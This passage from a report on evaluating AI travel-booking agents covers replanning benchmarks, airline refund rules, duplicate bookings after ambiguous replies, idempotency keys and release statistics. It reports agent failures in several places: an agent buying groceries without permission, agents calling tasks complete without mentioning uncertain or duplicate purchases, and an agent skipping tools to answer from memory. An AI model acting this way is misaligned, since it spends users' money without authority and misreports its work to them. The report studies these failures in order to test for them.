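Preservation counts every booking equally, even though swapping one airport transfer for another makes no difference to the traveller, while moving a concert may defeat the purpose of the trip. It also ignores what replaces the lost booking, so a hotel across the street and a hotel an hour away score the same. It is useful for spotting an agent that makes many unnecessary changes, but developers should report it alongside the extra cost and travel time. If a scenario needs a single correct answer, the developer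 can state the preference in the request, such as "keep Friday as planned, even if it costs more".

*TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) builds travellers' tolerance for change into the test, so the right repair can depend on the traveller. Each of its 1,000 trips lasts three, five or seven days and has one disruption, which affects a single activity, a whole day or most of the plan. Half of the travellers are flexible. The others want to stay as close to the original plan as possible, and if one activity is disrupted, they accept a change to that activity only.

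The models tested, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, are now old, and the most useful results are about how to score agents. On seven-day trips, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded to the disruption every time, which would have earned it a perfect score on a test that counted responses alone, but only 3% of its revised plans met all the requirements.

Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) conclude in the conference version of the paper that models handle disruptions less well as trips get longer. The 2025 figures show this clearly only for GPT-4o, which resolved 90% of disruptions on three-day trips and 80% on seven-day trips. The two small models did worst on five-day trips. The effect of length also depends on the measure used, since GPT-4o's revised plans met all the requirements most often on five-day trips.

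Two of TripTide's measures of change can also miss changes to a plan, because they compare only the average scores of the old and new plans, for example on how close the attractions are to public transport. If an agent replaced every attraction with another one equally close to a station, the measure would show no change. A third measure compares the order of the stops directly and would detect the replacements.

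Three experts also read 100 of the revised plans and found failures like the early flight to Lindholm. Some plans fixed the affected activity but not its consequences, such as an earlier departure that left later activities squeezed together. Others replaced a closed attraction with one that was also closed at that hour. In one case, the model replaced an 18:00 garden tour, which was impossible because it would be dark, with a visit to a zoo at 19:30.

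### Replanning, asking and giving up

The September study gives a repair method one complete problem, but a real user reports a change partway through a conversation and may have mentioned the important requirements several messages earlier. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 such conversations, with 570 user messages in all. The trips cover 40 Chinese cities, with fixed data on trains, flights, hotels, restaurants, attractions and weather.

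After each message, the agent has to choose between three responses, and a wrong choice means that the test does not go on to grade any itinerary:

- A full plan is the normal response, including when the user reports rain or a closure.
- A question is right only when the agent can't proceed without the answer. If the user writes "change the restaurant" in a trip with nine meals, the agent has to ask which one.
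- A report that no solution exists is right only when the requirements are clear, the user has accepted such an answer, and the data prove that nothing fits. An example is a user who fixes the date and budget and wants no further questions, when every route costs too much.

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* and *Trip+* differ on what an agent should do when a hotel the user insisted on becomes unavailable. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, the agent should report that no valid plan exists. Under the rules of *Trip+*, it should normally ask which requirement to relax, unless the user has ruled out questions. In practice, a good agent would do both in one message, such as "The hotel you wanted is full. Would another one nearby do?" A scenario should either accept that message or state in the request whether the agent may ask.

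In the conversations about disruptions, the user makes a request and then reports two problems, such as bad weather, crowds, heavy traffic, a closure or a transport failure. Chen and colleagues give detailed results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall. It chose the right kind of response 90% of the time. Its scores fell to 0.60 out of 1 for incorporating the new condition and 0.77 for keeping earlier requirements.

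Chen and colleagues read too much into the 90% when they take it as evidence that the model reliably detects changes in the environment. The user announces each change, so there is little to detect. A new plan is also the right response in most of these conversations, so an agent that always produced one would do well too. The 0.60 is more informative because the model knew about the rain and still often failed to produce a plan that dealt with it properly.

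To check whether an agent remembers earlier requests, *Trip+* keeps a hidden list of the requirements that apply after each message:

H_t = (H_{t−1} ∪ new requirements) \ cancelled requirements

Here H_t is the list after message t, ∪ adds items, and \ removes them. If the user asks for a hotel with a pool in the first message and reports a storm in the third, the pool stays on the list because the user hasn't withdrawn it. An agent that moves the user to an indoor museum and a hotel without a pool deals with the storm but fails to meet the earlier request.

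Memory got worse as requests accumulated. In conversations where the user's needs changed three times, Gemini's score for keeping earlier requirements fell to 0.71 by the last message. The longest conversations mixed changed needs, unclear requests and disruptions. When an unclear request came in the third message, Gemini scored only 0.41 for carrying out the new request. Across all conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 0.55 for keeping earlier requirements, while Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 0.75. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

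*Trip+* also assesses whether a valid plan would be pleasant. It flagged pace problems in 99% of Gemini's valid plans and fatigue problems in 97%. Models may well plan exhausting trips, but a check that nearly every plan fails can't help a developer choose between two repairs. Language models made some of these judgements, and the four judges agreed only moderately on how to rank the tested models.

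### Airline rules as test material

Most research on repairing plans leaves out the rules for who pays when a plan changes. The simulated airline in τ-bench has a full set of these rules, and its customer-service agent has to apply the cancellation rules itself because the tools don't check them.

A customer can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. After that, business-class passengers can always cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance and a reason related to health or weather. Compensation has separate conditions. These invented cases follow from the rules:

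| Situation | Cancel and refund? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Economy, no insurance, booked last week, plans changed, gold member | No | None |
| The same ticket, booked 23 hours ago | Yes | None |
| Economy with insurance, customer is ill | Yes | None |
| Airline cancelled; regular member in economy without insurance demands compensation | Yes | None |
| Airline cancelled; silver member with three passengers demands compensation | Yes | $300 certificate |
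| Airline cancelled; the same silver member does not complain | Yes | None, and the agent should not offer any |
| Customer has flown the outbound leg and wants to cancel the return | The agent can't help and must transfer the customer to a person | None |

The gold member is a good test of whether the agent resists pressure. The simulated customer can mention years of loyalty, claim that another employee promised a refund, and ask three times. Membership makes no difference under the cancellation rules, so the booking must be unchanged at the end. In a harder version, the customer claims that the airline cancelled the flight, although the database lists it as available. The agent has to look up the flight before deciding.

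An agent that does nothing would pass this test, so each case where the agent should refuse a refund needs a matching case where one fact differs and the refund is due. The simulated time is always 15:00 on 15 May 2024, so a tester can date one booking 23 hours before that and the other 25 hours before.

An agent can also pass without applying the rule by transferring the customer to a human. The policy allows a transfer only when the agent can't handle the request itself, and the agent can refuse a refund. But a transfer does not change the database, so the end-state check can't distinguish it from a refusal. The tester has to look for transfers in the log.

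Yao and colleagues also measured how much the written rules matter. When they removed the rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline scenarios, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the online shop. The shop's rules are closer to common sense, whereas an agent can't guess that an airline offers $100 per passenger after a cancellation and $50 after a delay.

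In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) read through GPT-4o's conversations and found that it sometimes carried out requests that its rules forbade. They attribute this to the model losing track of earlier instructions in long conversations. Their remedy adds the relevant rules and suggested tools to each customer message. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 42.4% to 47.2% on the airline scenarios but lowered it from 60.5% to 58.3% on the shop scenarios. Repeating the rules therefore seems to help most where they are hard to guess.

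The same researchers found that the simulated customers also drift from their instructions, usually late in a conversation. If the customer doesn't insist in a test of how the agent handles insistence, the agent passes without facing any pressure. Testers can script the demands in advance or discard runs in which the customer gave up early.

A developer can also use these rules to test a traveller's own agent. This airline compensates only customers who complain and ask, so an agent that accepts a refund for the silver member's party of three without doing so loses $300. The developer can have a program play the airline, then check that the traveller's agent claims what is due and doesn't invent an illness to get a refund.

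### A storm begins as a forecast

In these tests, a disruption is already certain when the agent learns of it. In the September study, the flight, hotel and attraction all become unavailable at the same time, before the traveller has left home. *Trip+* spreads its events over several messages, but the later messages don't revise a probability given earlier. A real storm starts as a forecast that strengthens or weakens over several days, and it can arrive when the traveller is halfway through the trip.

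A forecast changes what the agent should do, partly because of the airline's refund rules. Suppose a traveller paid $200 for an uninsured economy flight on Thursday. If the airport closes, the airline refunds the fare, but if the flight leaves as planned, the ticket is worthless unless the traveller is on board. A non-refundable train ticket costs $150 now and will cost $300 if the airport closes. The agent can wait, or it can buy the train ticket now and keep the flight until the airline decides whether to cancel.

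| Chance that the airport closes | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of buying the train ticket now |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 × $200 + 0.3 × $300 = $230 | 0.7 × $350 + 0.3 × $150 = $290 |
| 60% | 0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $300 = $260 | 0.4 × $350 + 0.6 × $150 = $230 |

If the user has allowed a second ticket, the agent should buy it once the forecast rises above 50%. With a forecast of 30% on Tuesday and 60% on Wednesday, the agent should wait on Tuesday and buy on Wednesday. A traveller who must arrive on time should buy sooner, because the train may sell out.

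The usual end-state check would grade this scenario badly because the weather would determine whether an agent that bought the train ticket on Tuesday or one that ignored the forecast looked wise. The tester can instead check each day's decision against the forecast the agent had at the time, or run the scenario many times, with the storm arriving as often as the forecast implies, and compare the average costs.

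## Lost confirmations and failing booking systems

In the hurricane scenario, the agent has to buy a $240 seat on the 19:00 flight to Eastham. Suppose it sends the booking request and gets a timeout instead of a ticket number. The airline may have issued the ticket but the confirmation was lost, or the request may never have reached the airline. The agent sees the same error either way. An *ambiguous reply* is a response, or the lack of one, that leaves it unclear whether a booking or payment went through.

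If the agent books again, it may buy a second ticket, which would raise the cost of the trip from $490 to $730, over the $600 limit. If it assumes that the booking worked and moves on to the coach, the traveller may turn up at the airport without a seat. An agent that looks up its bookings before deciding avoids both mistakes, as long as the airline's records are up to date.

A test needs one version of the scenario in which the booking went through and one in which it didn't. With only the first, an agent that never retries would get full marks, and with only the second, so would an agent that always retries. Everything the agent sees up to and including the ambiguous reply must be identical in both versions, or the agent could tell them apart by a clue that no real airline would give it.

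### What agents do after an ambiguous reply

Zhu and colleagues built such pairs into *AGIBenchmark*. Twelve of its 24 tasks involve an action such as booking a train or refunding an order. Each of the 15 open-weight models attempted every task in a base run and a corrected run. Each model attempted the 12 action tasks twice more with an ambiguous reply, once in each version. That makes 72 runs per model and 1,080 in all.

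The trip to Calderford is one of the twelve. It includes an outbound train, a hotel and a disrupted return journey. The traveller already has a ticket home, but a new timetable leaves only 4 minutes to change trains, and the travel rules require 12. The agent has to move the return to a later train, which is free, without cancelling the original ticket. When it books the outbound train, the reply is "submitted", with a note that the operator has not confirmed the result. The agent can check whether the ticket exists by listing the traveller's bookings. The reference solution takes 11 to 13 tool calls. Even without an ambiguous reply, the models completed the three travel tasks in only 13 of 45 runs.

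Across the twelve tasks, the models succeeded in 70 of 180 base runs. After an ambiguous reply, they succeeded in 67 of 180 runs when the action had taken effect, but in 14 of 180 when it had not. The two best models, Gemma 4 31B and a 27B version of Qwen 3.6, each completed 11 of the 12 base tasks, but only 2 of 12 when the action had silently failed.

The event logs show that the agent received the ambiguous reply in 310 runs. It checked the affected booking or record first in 63 of them and retried first in 12. In the other 235 it neither successfully checked nor retried, and in 214 of those it submitted its work as finished. The agent had also done neither in 52 of the 67 successful runs where the action had taken effect, so those successes were luck. A test that included only cases where the action had taken effect would have found almost no problem.

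Zhu and colleagues made this breakdown after seeing the scores, and each model ran only once per version, so results for single tasks are unreliable. On one weekend itinerary, the models even did better with an ambiguous reply (11 of 30 runs) than without one (3 of 15). Still, the difference between 67 and 14 is far too large to dismiss for these reasons. However, all the models are small enough to run on a single computer, and stronger ones behave differently.

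Corrected information did less damage, with a net loss of 32 successes in 360 pairs of runs. The losses were concentrated in a few tasks, including one in which the agent orders office chairs from the cheapest acceptable supplier. The correction raises the quantity from 36 to 44, which makes a different supplier cheaper. Ten models solved the base version, and seven of them failed after the correction. In the three software tasks, seven results improved and one got worse. An agent can see from a correction what has changed, but when it reads "submitted" it has to realise for itself that there is something to check.

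### When checking is not enough

Leading commercial models usually check whether an action went through before they repeat it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. The simulator records every action that takes effect, even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who is charged twice has paid too much until the refund arrives. The table shows how often agents duplicated an action after four of the twelve faults.

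| What happened to the request | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the agent got a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It went through, but the agent got a server error | 8% | 47% |
| It went through late, after the timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The seller received it twice | 74% | 75% |

The strongest models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handled an ordinary lost confirmation almost perfectly. They failed much more often when the request was still waiting in the seller's system. In that case, the agent checks, finds no booking and books again, and then the original request also goes through. When the seller receives a request twice, the agent gets a normal confirmation and has no reason to check, so the choice of model makes almost no difference.

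Waiting briefly before checking did not help. In 123 runs where the request went through late, the agent waited at least a minute before trying again, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved services whose records lag behind events. The agents allowed for the lag, but they counted from the error message instead of from when the request went through, which they could not know.

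Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can always work. Suppose a request times out at time t₀, and the seller's records lag by λ. Take any agent that is certain to complete the task within time T if the original request never goes through. It must then send a second request by t₀ + T. Now suppose that the original request does go through, but only after a delay δ, where

δ > T + λ

Until t₀ + T, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had disappeared. It therefore sends the second request, the original goes through later, and the customer pays twice. For example, if an agent always rebooks within 10 minutes and the records lag by 2 minutes, an airline that takes 15 minutes to process the first request will issue two tickets.

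If the seller guarantees a maximum processing time Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. In Li's test, when every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes raised the share of runs in which each action happened exactly once from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour raised the share only to 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. After a mass cancellation, the remaining seats could be gone by then.

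The agent can also ask a person whether the booking went through. On a service with no way to look up past actions, the strongest models contacted a human operator in 87% of runs where a fault could cause a duplicate, and the duplicate rate was 13%. The duplicate rate was 28% to 31% on services with searchable records, because agents trusted records that did not yet show the action. A travel scenario should therefore give the agent a way to contact the airline and include booking lists that are a few minutes out of date.

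### One key for each purchase

An *idempotency key* is a unique label that the agent, or the software around it, attaches to a request. If the seller's system receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of making a second sale. This lets the agent repeat a request without knowing what happened to the first one.

| After a timeout, the agent... | The airline had issued the ticket | The request never arrived | The request is still in progress |
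|---|---|---|---|
| Books again | Two tickets | One ticket | Two tickets |
| Stops | One ticket | No ticket | One ticket |
| Checks, and books again if it finds nothing | One ticket | One ticket | Two tickets |
| Repeats the request with its original key | One ticket | One ticket | One ticket |

Li's standard simulator had eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat, but only two of them accepted a key. When Li added keys to all eleven, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests that arrived twice, averaged over four models.

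Almost all the remaining duplicates for late requests came from agents that had sent the first request without a key, and two came from agents that changed the key for the second attempt, for instance by adding "-retry1". When agents reused the original key, there were no duplicates. Having ordinary software create and keep one key per purchase is safer than leaving this to the model.

Sellers typically reject an old key if the details of the request have changed. If the offer has expired and the fare is now $255, the agent can't book at the new price with the old key, and a new key would allow a second ticket, so the agent first has to find out whether the original request failed. A key also gives no protection if the agent gives up on one airline and buys from another, because the first airline may still issue its ticket. Developers should test both cases.

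None of Li's tasks involves buying a trip, although several involve charging cards. The instructions also required agents to perform every action exactly once, which few travellers would think to say. When Li removed that sentence, duplicate actions in cases that a check could have resolved rose from 4% to 7% for the strongest models tested and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones. A developer should leave this instruction out of the user's request, or the agent will look more careful in the test than it will be with customers.

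### Action logs and the seller's records

A key prevents a second purchase but doesn't show whether the first one worked. This matters if the agent's software crashes just after sending a request. To recover, the agent needs an *action log*, a lasting record where it enters each request before sending it and marks the entry complete once the result arrives. After restarting, it can check the seller's records to see whether each unfinished action took effect, a step called *reconciliation*. If those records don't settle the matter, the entry should stay open.

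Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured what these parts contribute. Xu saved 96 model responses that proposed actions, then replayed them through several versions of the surrounding software while injecting ten kinds of fault, such as a crash immediately after an action took effect. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. In 200 cases with a crash or a repeated request, three simpler designs each repeated the action 117 times, while the full design, with keys, a log and reconciliation, never repeated it.

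The simpler designs predictably failed because they could not recognise a repeated request. Xu's tests of the full design with parts removed are more informative. Without reconciliation, there were still no duplicates, but the software could not establish what had happened in any of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action. A traveller would be safe from paying twice but would not know whether the booking had gone through. With reconciliation, the software could always establish what had happened. When Xu removed the log and some related functions, recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 cases instead of all 300.

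Xu tested alerts, support tickets and case status changes, not purchases. Some repeated actions would have been harmless, since writing the same text into a ticket a second time changes nothing. In a later experiment with lost and delayed responses, the simpler designs repeated every alert and ticket update. They repeated none of the status changes, because the target accepted a change only if the case still had the expected earlier status. An airline that refuses to sell a passenger two seats on the same flight offers similar protection.

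The extra safety made the software slower. On Windows, the full design handled 3 actions per second, compared with about 21 for the simplest. The slowdown would matter to a large booking service but hardly to one traveller, who would typically wait around a tenth of a second. A more serious problem arose when the software could not save its evidence that an action had happened. It left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it did not mark actions complete without that evidence. Developers need to decide what an agent should tell the user when this happens, and test that it does so.

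### Tools that return errors or bad data

Many tests of failing tools leave out hidden bookings altogether. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, ran agents on simple tasks in travel, shopping, scheduling and customer support while a program made some of their tool calls fail. One experiment compared kinds of fault, with 80 runs for each:

| Fault | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 of 80 (98.75%) |
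| Incomplete replies | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| A mixture | 77 of 80 (96.25%) |
| Rate limits, where the service refuses requests that come too quickly | 75 of 80 (93.75%) |

Gupta concludes that agents handle timeouts well and rate limits worst, with some giving up instead of waiting. The difference is only four runs, too few to rank the faults. The tested models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

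A bigger problem with the timeout result is that Gupta's program returns the timeout message without running the tool, so the booking is never made and retrying is always right. An agent that retries after every timeout could score 98.75% on this test, yet buy two tickets from a real airline if the first request had gone through. ToolMaze, a June 2026 test of how agents replan when tools fail explicitly or implicitly, doesn't solve this problem. Li points out that neither benchmark tracks whether a failed request took effect.

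Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tried to inject faults in realistic proportions. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and used a language model to classify the failures. Of the failures they used, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed data that arrived with no sign of an error, and 10% were delays or no response. In 91% of cases the fault was permanent, meaning it would recur until someone fixed it.

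They then gave 25 tasks to two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model in three agent frameworks, with and without faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model graded the results. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23 when faults could occur.

Not all of this drop reflects poor recovery, because even a perfect agent may be unable to finish once a permanent fault has disabled a tool. The best it can do then is report the problem. The mix of faults also probably overrepresents permanent ones, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely file bug reports about timeouts that go away. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were temporary or intermittent, so the study provides very little evidence about whether agents retry sensibly.

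Some agents got good marks by avoiding the tools. One converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Converting kilometres to miles from memory may do no harm, but an agent that quoted fares from memory would be inventing them. An end-state check would catch such an agent when the task requires a booking, but when the task is only to find a price, the test also needs to check that the price came from a tool.

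Using a larger model did not clearly help. Under faults, the 120-billion-parameter version finished 91.1% of its runs and the 20-billion version finished 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger version also did not keep a greater share of its fault-free score. Gupta likewise found GPT-4o no more reliable than Gemini 2.0 Flash, although GPT-4o cost 82 times as much. The choice of model can still matter, since Li found large differences between models when a simple check was enough to prevent a duplicate.

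### Finding the part that needs repair

A double booking can originate in the model, the software that runs it, or the seller's system. Li's experiment separates these by changing one at a time. When a check could reveal what had happened, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the tool's design for 30%. When a check could not reveal it, the tool's design accounted for 81% and the model for only 8%, so switching to a stronger model would probably do little to prevent these duplicates.

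The choice of agent framework barely mattered in Li's study, but Iannillo and colleagues found some evidence that it does matter. The two results are compatible. Li counted duplicates made by strong models that had similar instructions in every framework, while Iannillo and colleagues graded weaker models' answers after tools had stopped working. The frameworks in the Iannillo study also made different numbers of tool calls, so they encountered different numbers of faults.

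Automatic retries in the surrounding software did far more harm. Many programs repeat a failed request without reporting it to the model. When Li turned these retries on, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software had already repeated the action before the timeout reached the model, so a tester who read only the conversation would have seen nothing wrong.

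Software can also make a capable model score badly. In *AGIBenchmark*, a small NVIDIA model completed no tasks, but Zhu and colleagues report that 60 of its 72 runs ended because it wrote a tool call in a format the server did not recognise. The same server had read 202 of the model's other replies without trouble. The score of zero mostly reflects a poor match between the model and the server, which an engineer might be able to fix in an afternoon.

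To tell such cases apart, a simulator should record what the model requested, what its software sent and what the seller's system did.

| What the records show | Part to repair | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model books again without checking | Model | Clearer instructions, training or a stronger model |
| The model makes one request and its software sends two | Surrounding software | No automatic retries for purchases that lack a key |
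| The software sends one request and the seller acts on it twice | Seller's system | Support for keys |
| The model checks, finds nothing and books again, and the first request then goes through | Seller's system | Support for keys, or a guaranteed maximum processing time |

After a repair, the developer should test the whole system again, because the parts affect each other. Li added a software layer that was supposed to check before allowing any identical retry. It helped the weaker model, but with late requests it made GPT-6 Sol less cautious. The model asked the human operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

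Even when nobody can prevent a duplicate, the agent can say that the outcome is uncertain. In Li's main experiment, agents rarely did. Of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A user who read that report would have no reason to check the card statement. For the flight to Eastham, a good message would be: "The airline hasn't confirmed your seat. I haven't tried again, because that could buy a second ticket." Testers should count this as correct reporting, then continue the scenario until the airline issues the ticket or rejects the request, so that they can also test whether the agent comes back to finish the job.

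## Repeated runs and the decision to release

To decide whether to release an agent, a developer needs to know how often it would fail with customers and how much harm it would do, which a single run of the hurricane scenario can't show. The usual method is to run a set of scenarios repeatedly, grade the failures by harm and compare the results with limits. If the agent exceeds a limit, the developer fixes and retests it.

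### Choosing the scenarios

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early in development, when most changes to an agent have large effects. A release decision needs many more, because by then the remaining failures are rarer.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, helps developers add missing test scenarios. It covers broken components, such as a flight search that times out, and failures of coordination, such as a lost message between a flight agent and a hotel agent. It also covers disrupted business processes, such as a fare that expires while a manager is approving the trip. Developers miss these disruptions most often because every system appears to be working.

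The scenarios themselves can be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline scenarios because another team had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous requests. Agents scored much better on the 26, so GPT-4o's 35% on the full set probably understates its ability. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

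Anthropic suggests a simple check: two experts should independently agree on whether a run passes.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

An agent that passes a scenario today may fail it tomorrow. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k separate attempts at the same scenario, averaged over the scenarios. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs of each scenario, the estimate is:

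pass^k = average over scenarios of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and n must be at least k. The fraction is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs, both runs succeeded in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 28/45, or about 62%.

For k = 8, the same ten runs give 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, uses this example and concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of all having a good experience. Ten runs are too few to support that conclusion. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The estimator is correct on average, but with ten runs it gives 2.2% after eight successes, 20% after nine and 100% after ten. A developer should average the estimates over many scenarios, or run each scenario far more than k times.

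Agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k:

| Success rate by scenario | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every scenario | 90% | 0.9^8 ≈ 43% |
| 100% on half of them, 80% on the other half | 90% | (1 + 0.8^8) / 2 ≈ 58% |
| 100% on nine tenths of them, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The last agent has the highest pass^8, but it fails the same tenth of the scenarios every time, and those might be all the ones in which an airport closes. Consistent failures are easy to find, though, so the developer can keep the agent away from such trips until it is repaired.

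In the τ-bench shop, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a scenario, was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every scenario, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have passed some scenarios almost every time and others rarely.

A similar-looking measure, *pass@k*, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits tasks such as writing code, where a person can throw away the bad attempts, but it doesn't suit booking travel, because a traveller can't throw away wrong bookings.

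Pass^8 is a reasonable guide for someone who books eight similar trips a year. It is less useful to a company that handles a million bookings, because almost any agent will fail at least once over that many attempts. The company learns more from the number of failures per thousand purchases.

Newer models still have this problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Models that could solve a task often did so in only some of the runs, and overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

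### What zero failures show

Suppose an agent makes no unauthorised purchase in 300 runs. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, since a rare failure may simply not have occurred. The usual upper bound is the failure rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
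|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But a company that handles a million purchases can't use 300 clean runs to rule out 10,000 unauthorised ones. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and represent what customers will ask for. Three hundred storm scenarios can set a bound on failures in storms, but they provide little evidence about ordinary days, so a developer should report results for storms and ordinary days separately.

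Running one scenario 300 times does not meet these conditions either. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues keep the customer's instructions and the database the same in every repeat, and only the wording of the conversation and the agent's choices vary. Three hundred repeats without a failure would show only that the agent almost never fails in that one situation.

Suppose an agent always buys a second ticket in one out of every 20 situations that customers meet. A developer who picks ten situations at random and runs each 30 times has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing the fault. If the developer instead uses the same 300 runs to test 300 randomly picked situations once each, the chance falls to about one in five million.

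Repeated runs are still useful for finding scenarios that an agent passes only some of the time, and for checking whether a fix works. A sensible plan is to run many different scenarios once, then repeat the ones the agent failed and those where a mistake would do the most harm.

Rewording the request is an easy way to add some variety. Booking.com does this to test its agents' consistency, according to ZenML's *AI Agent Evaluation Framework for Travel and Accommodation Platform* (2026), a summary of the company's methods. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, most models handled injected tool faults well, but some did worse when only the wording changed. Rewording the hurricane request twenty times, however, still tests only one hurricane, so the developer also needs different routes, prices and events.

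### Grading failures by harm

Suppose a test has 950 runs in which the agent only searches and 50 in which it can buy. The agent completes every search but makes an unauthorised purchase in five of the other runs. Its overall success rate is 99.5%, yet it misuses the user's money in 10% of the runs where it can buy. Adding more search-only runs would raise the overall rate without making the agent safer.

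Rabanser and colleagues grade violations by severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is:

Safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

If the five purchases count as high severity, the score is 1 − 0.005 × 1 = 0.995, which looks as reassuring as the average. The formula should cover only the runs in which the agent could have bought something, which gives 0.90. The weights are also a matter of judgement, since they treat four minor violations as equal to one severe one. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. In their τ-bench runs, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

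OpenAI's tests of Operator, a 2025 browser agent, show why purchases should be counted separately. The *Operator system card* says the agent could make mistakes that are hard to reverse, and lists safeguards including confirmation prompts before critical actions. Sherwood News reported that in one test of 100 sample tasks, 13% ended in mistakes such as emailing the wrong person or ordering the wrong food, and that safeguards cut the error rate by about 90%.

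In February 2025, soon after Operator's release, a journalist asked it to compare grocery prices, and it spent $31.43 on a delivery without permission, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI told the Washington Post that Operator occasionally failed to ask for confirmation. When OpenAI changed the model that May, it repeated its confirmation test. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%, and in 100% of those that involved a financial transaction.

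The second figure is the one that matters for a shopping agent, and it means that none of the missed confirmations involved a payment. The 100% is stronger evidence if the test included many different transactions. With thirty, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

### Setting the limits

A developer who sets the limits after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the agent passes. Girme, Miller and colleagues describe practice at Airbnb in *Eval-driven development*. They advise teams to decide at the outset what must be true before a release, and to name one person to settle disagreements about what counts as correct.

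The limits below are invented. They apply to 300 different scenarios in which the agent can spend money.

| Harm | Example | Failures allowed | Upper 95% bound at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Buys a non-refundable $419 ticket under a $400 limit | 0 | 1.0% |
| Moderate | Tells the user that an unconfirmed booking is complete | 3 | 2.6% |
| Minor | Asks about a price that the user had already allowed | 15 | 7.6% |

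The agent has to meet all three limits, so a good result in one row can't make up for a bad one in another.

The rule must specify the number of scenarios. An agent that fails severely once in 1,000 runs on average has a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without a severe failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 3,000. If the rule required only "no severe failures", a developer could meet it by testing less.

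A model that grades conversations is too inaccurate to enforce the first row. Girme and colleagues recommend relying on such a judge only if its agreement with human experts is at least in the high 80s per cent. That may be good enough for judging tone, but a judge that is wrong in 12% of cases can't measure a failure rate of 1%, so detecting severe failures requires checking the actual bookings and payments.

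How strict the limits should be also depends on whether a person approves the agent's purchases. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent acting alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work a person approves. If the user reviews every purchase, a developer might let the agent propose an unsuitable flight slightly more often. The limit on duplicate charges should stay the same, because the user's approval can't prevent a duplicate charge that occurs afterward.

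### Who tests the agent and who tests the shop

The published guidance divides the work between the agent's developer and the *merchant*, meaning the shop or airline that makes the sale.

| Guidance | Who runs the tests | Status | What the tests examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The agent's developer | Recommended | The agent and its software, with faults injected into the services it uses |
| OpenAI | The merchant | Required before going live | The merchant's checkout |
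| Mastercard | The merchant | Recommended | Mainly the merchant's site, but with real agents, so partly both |

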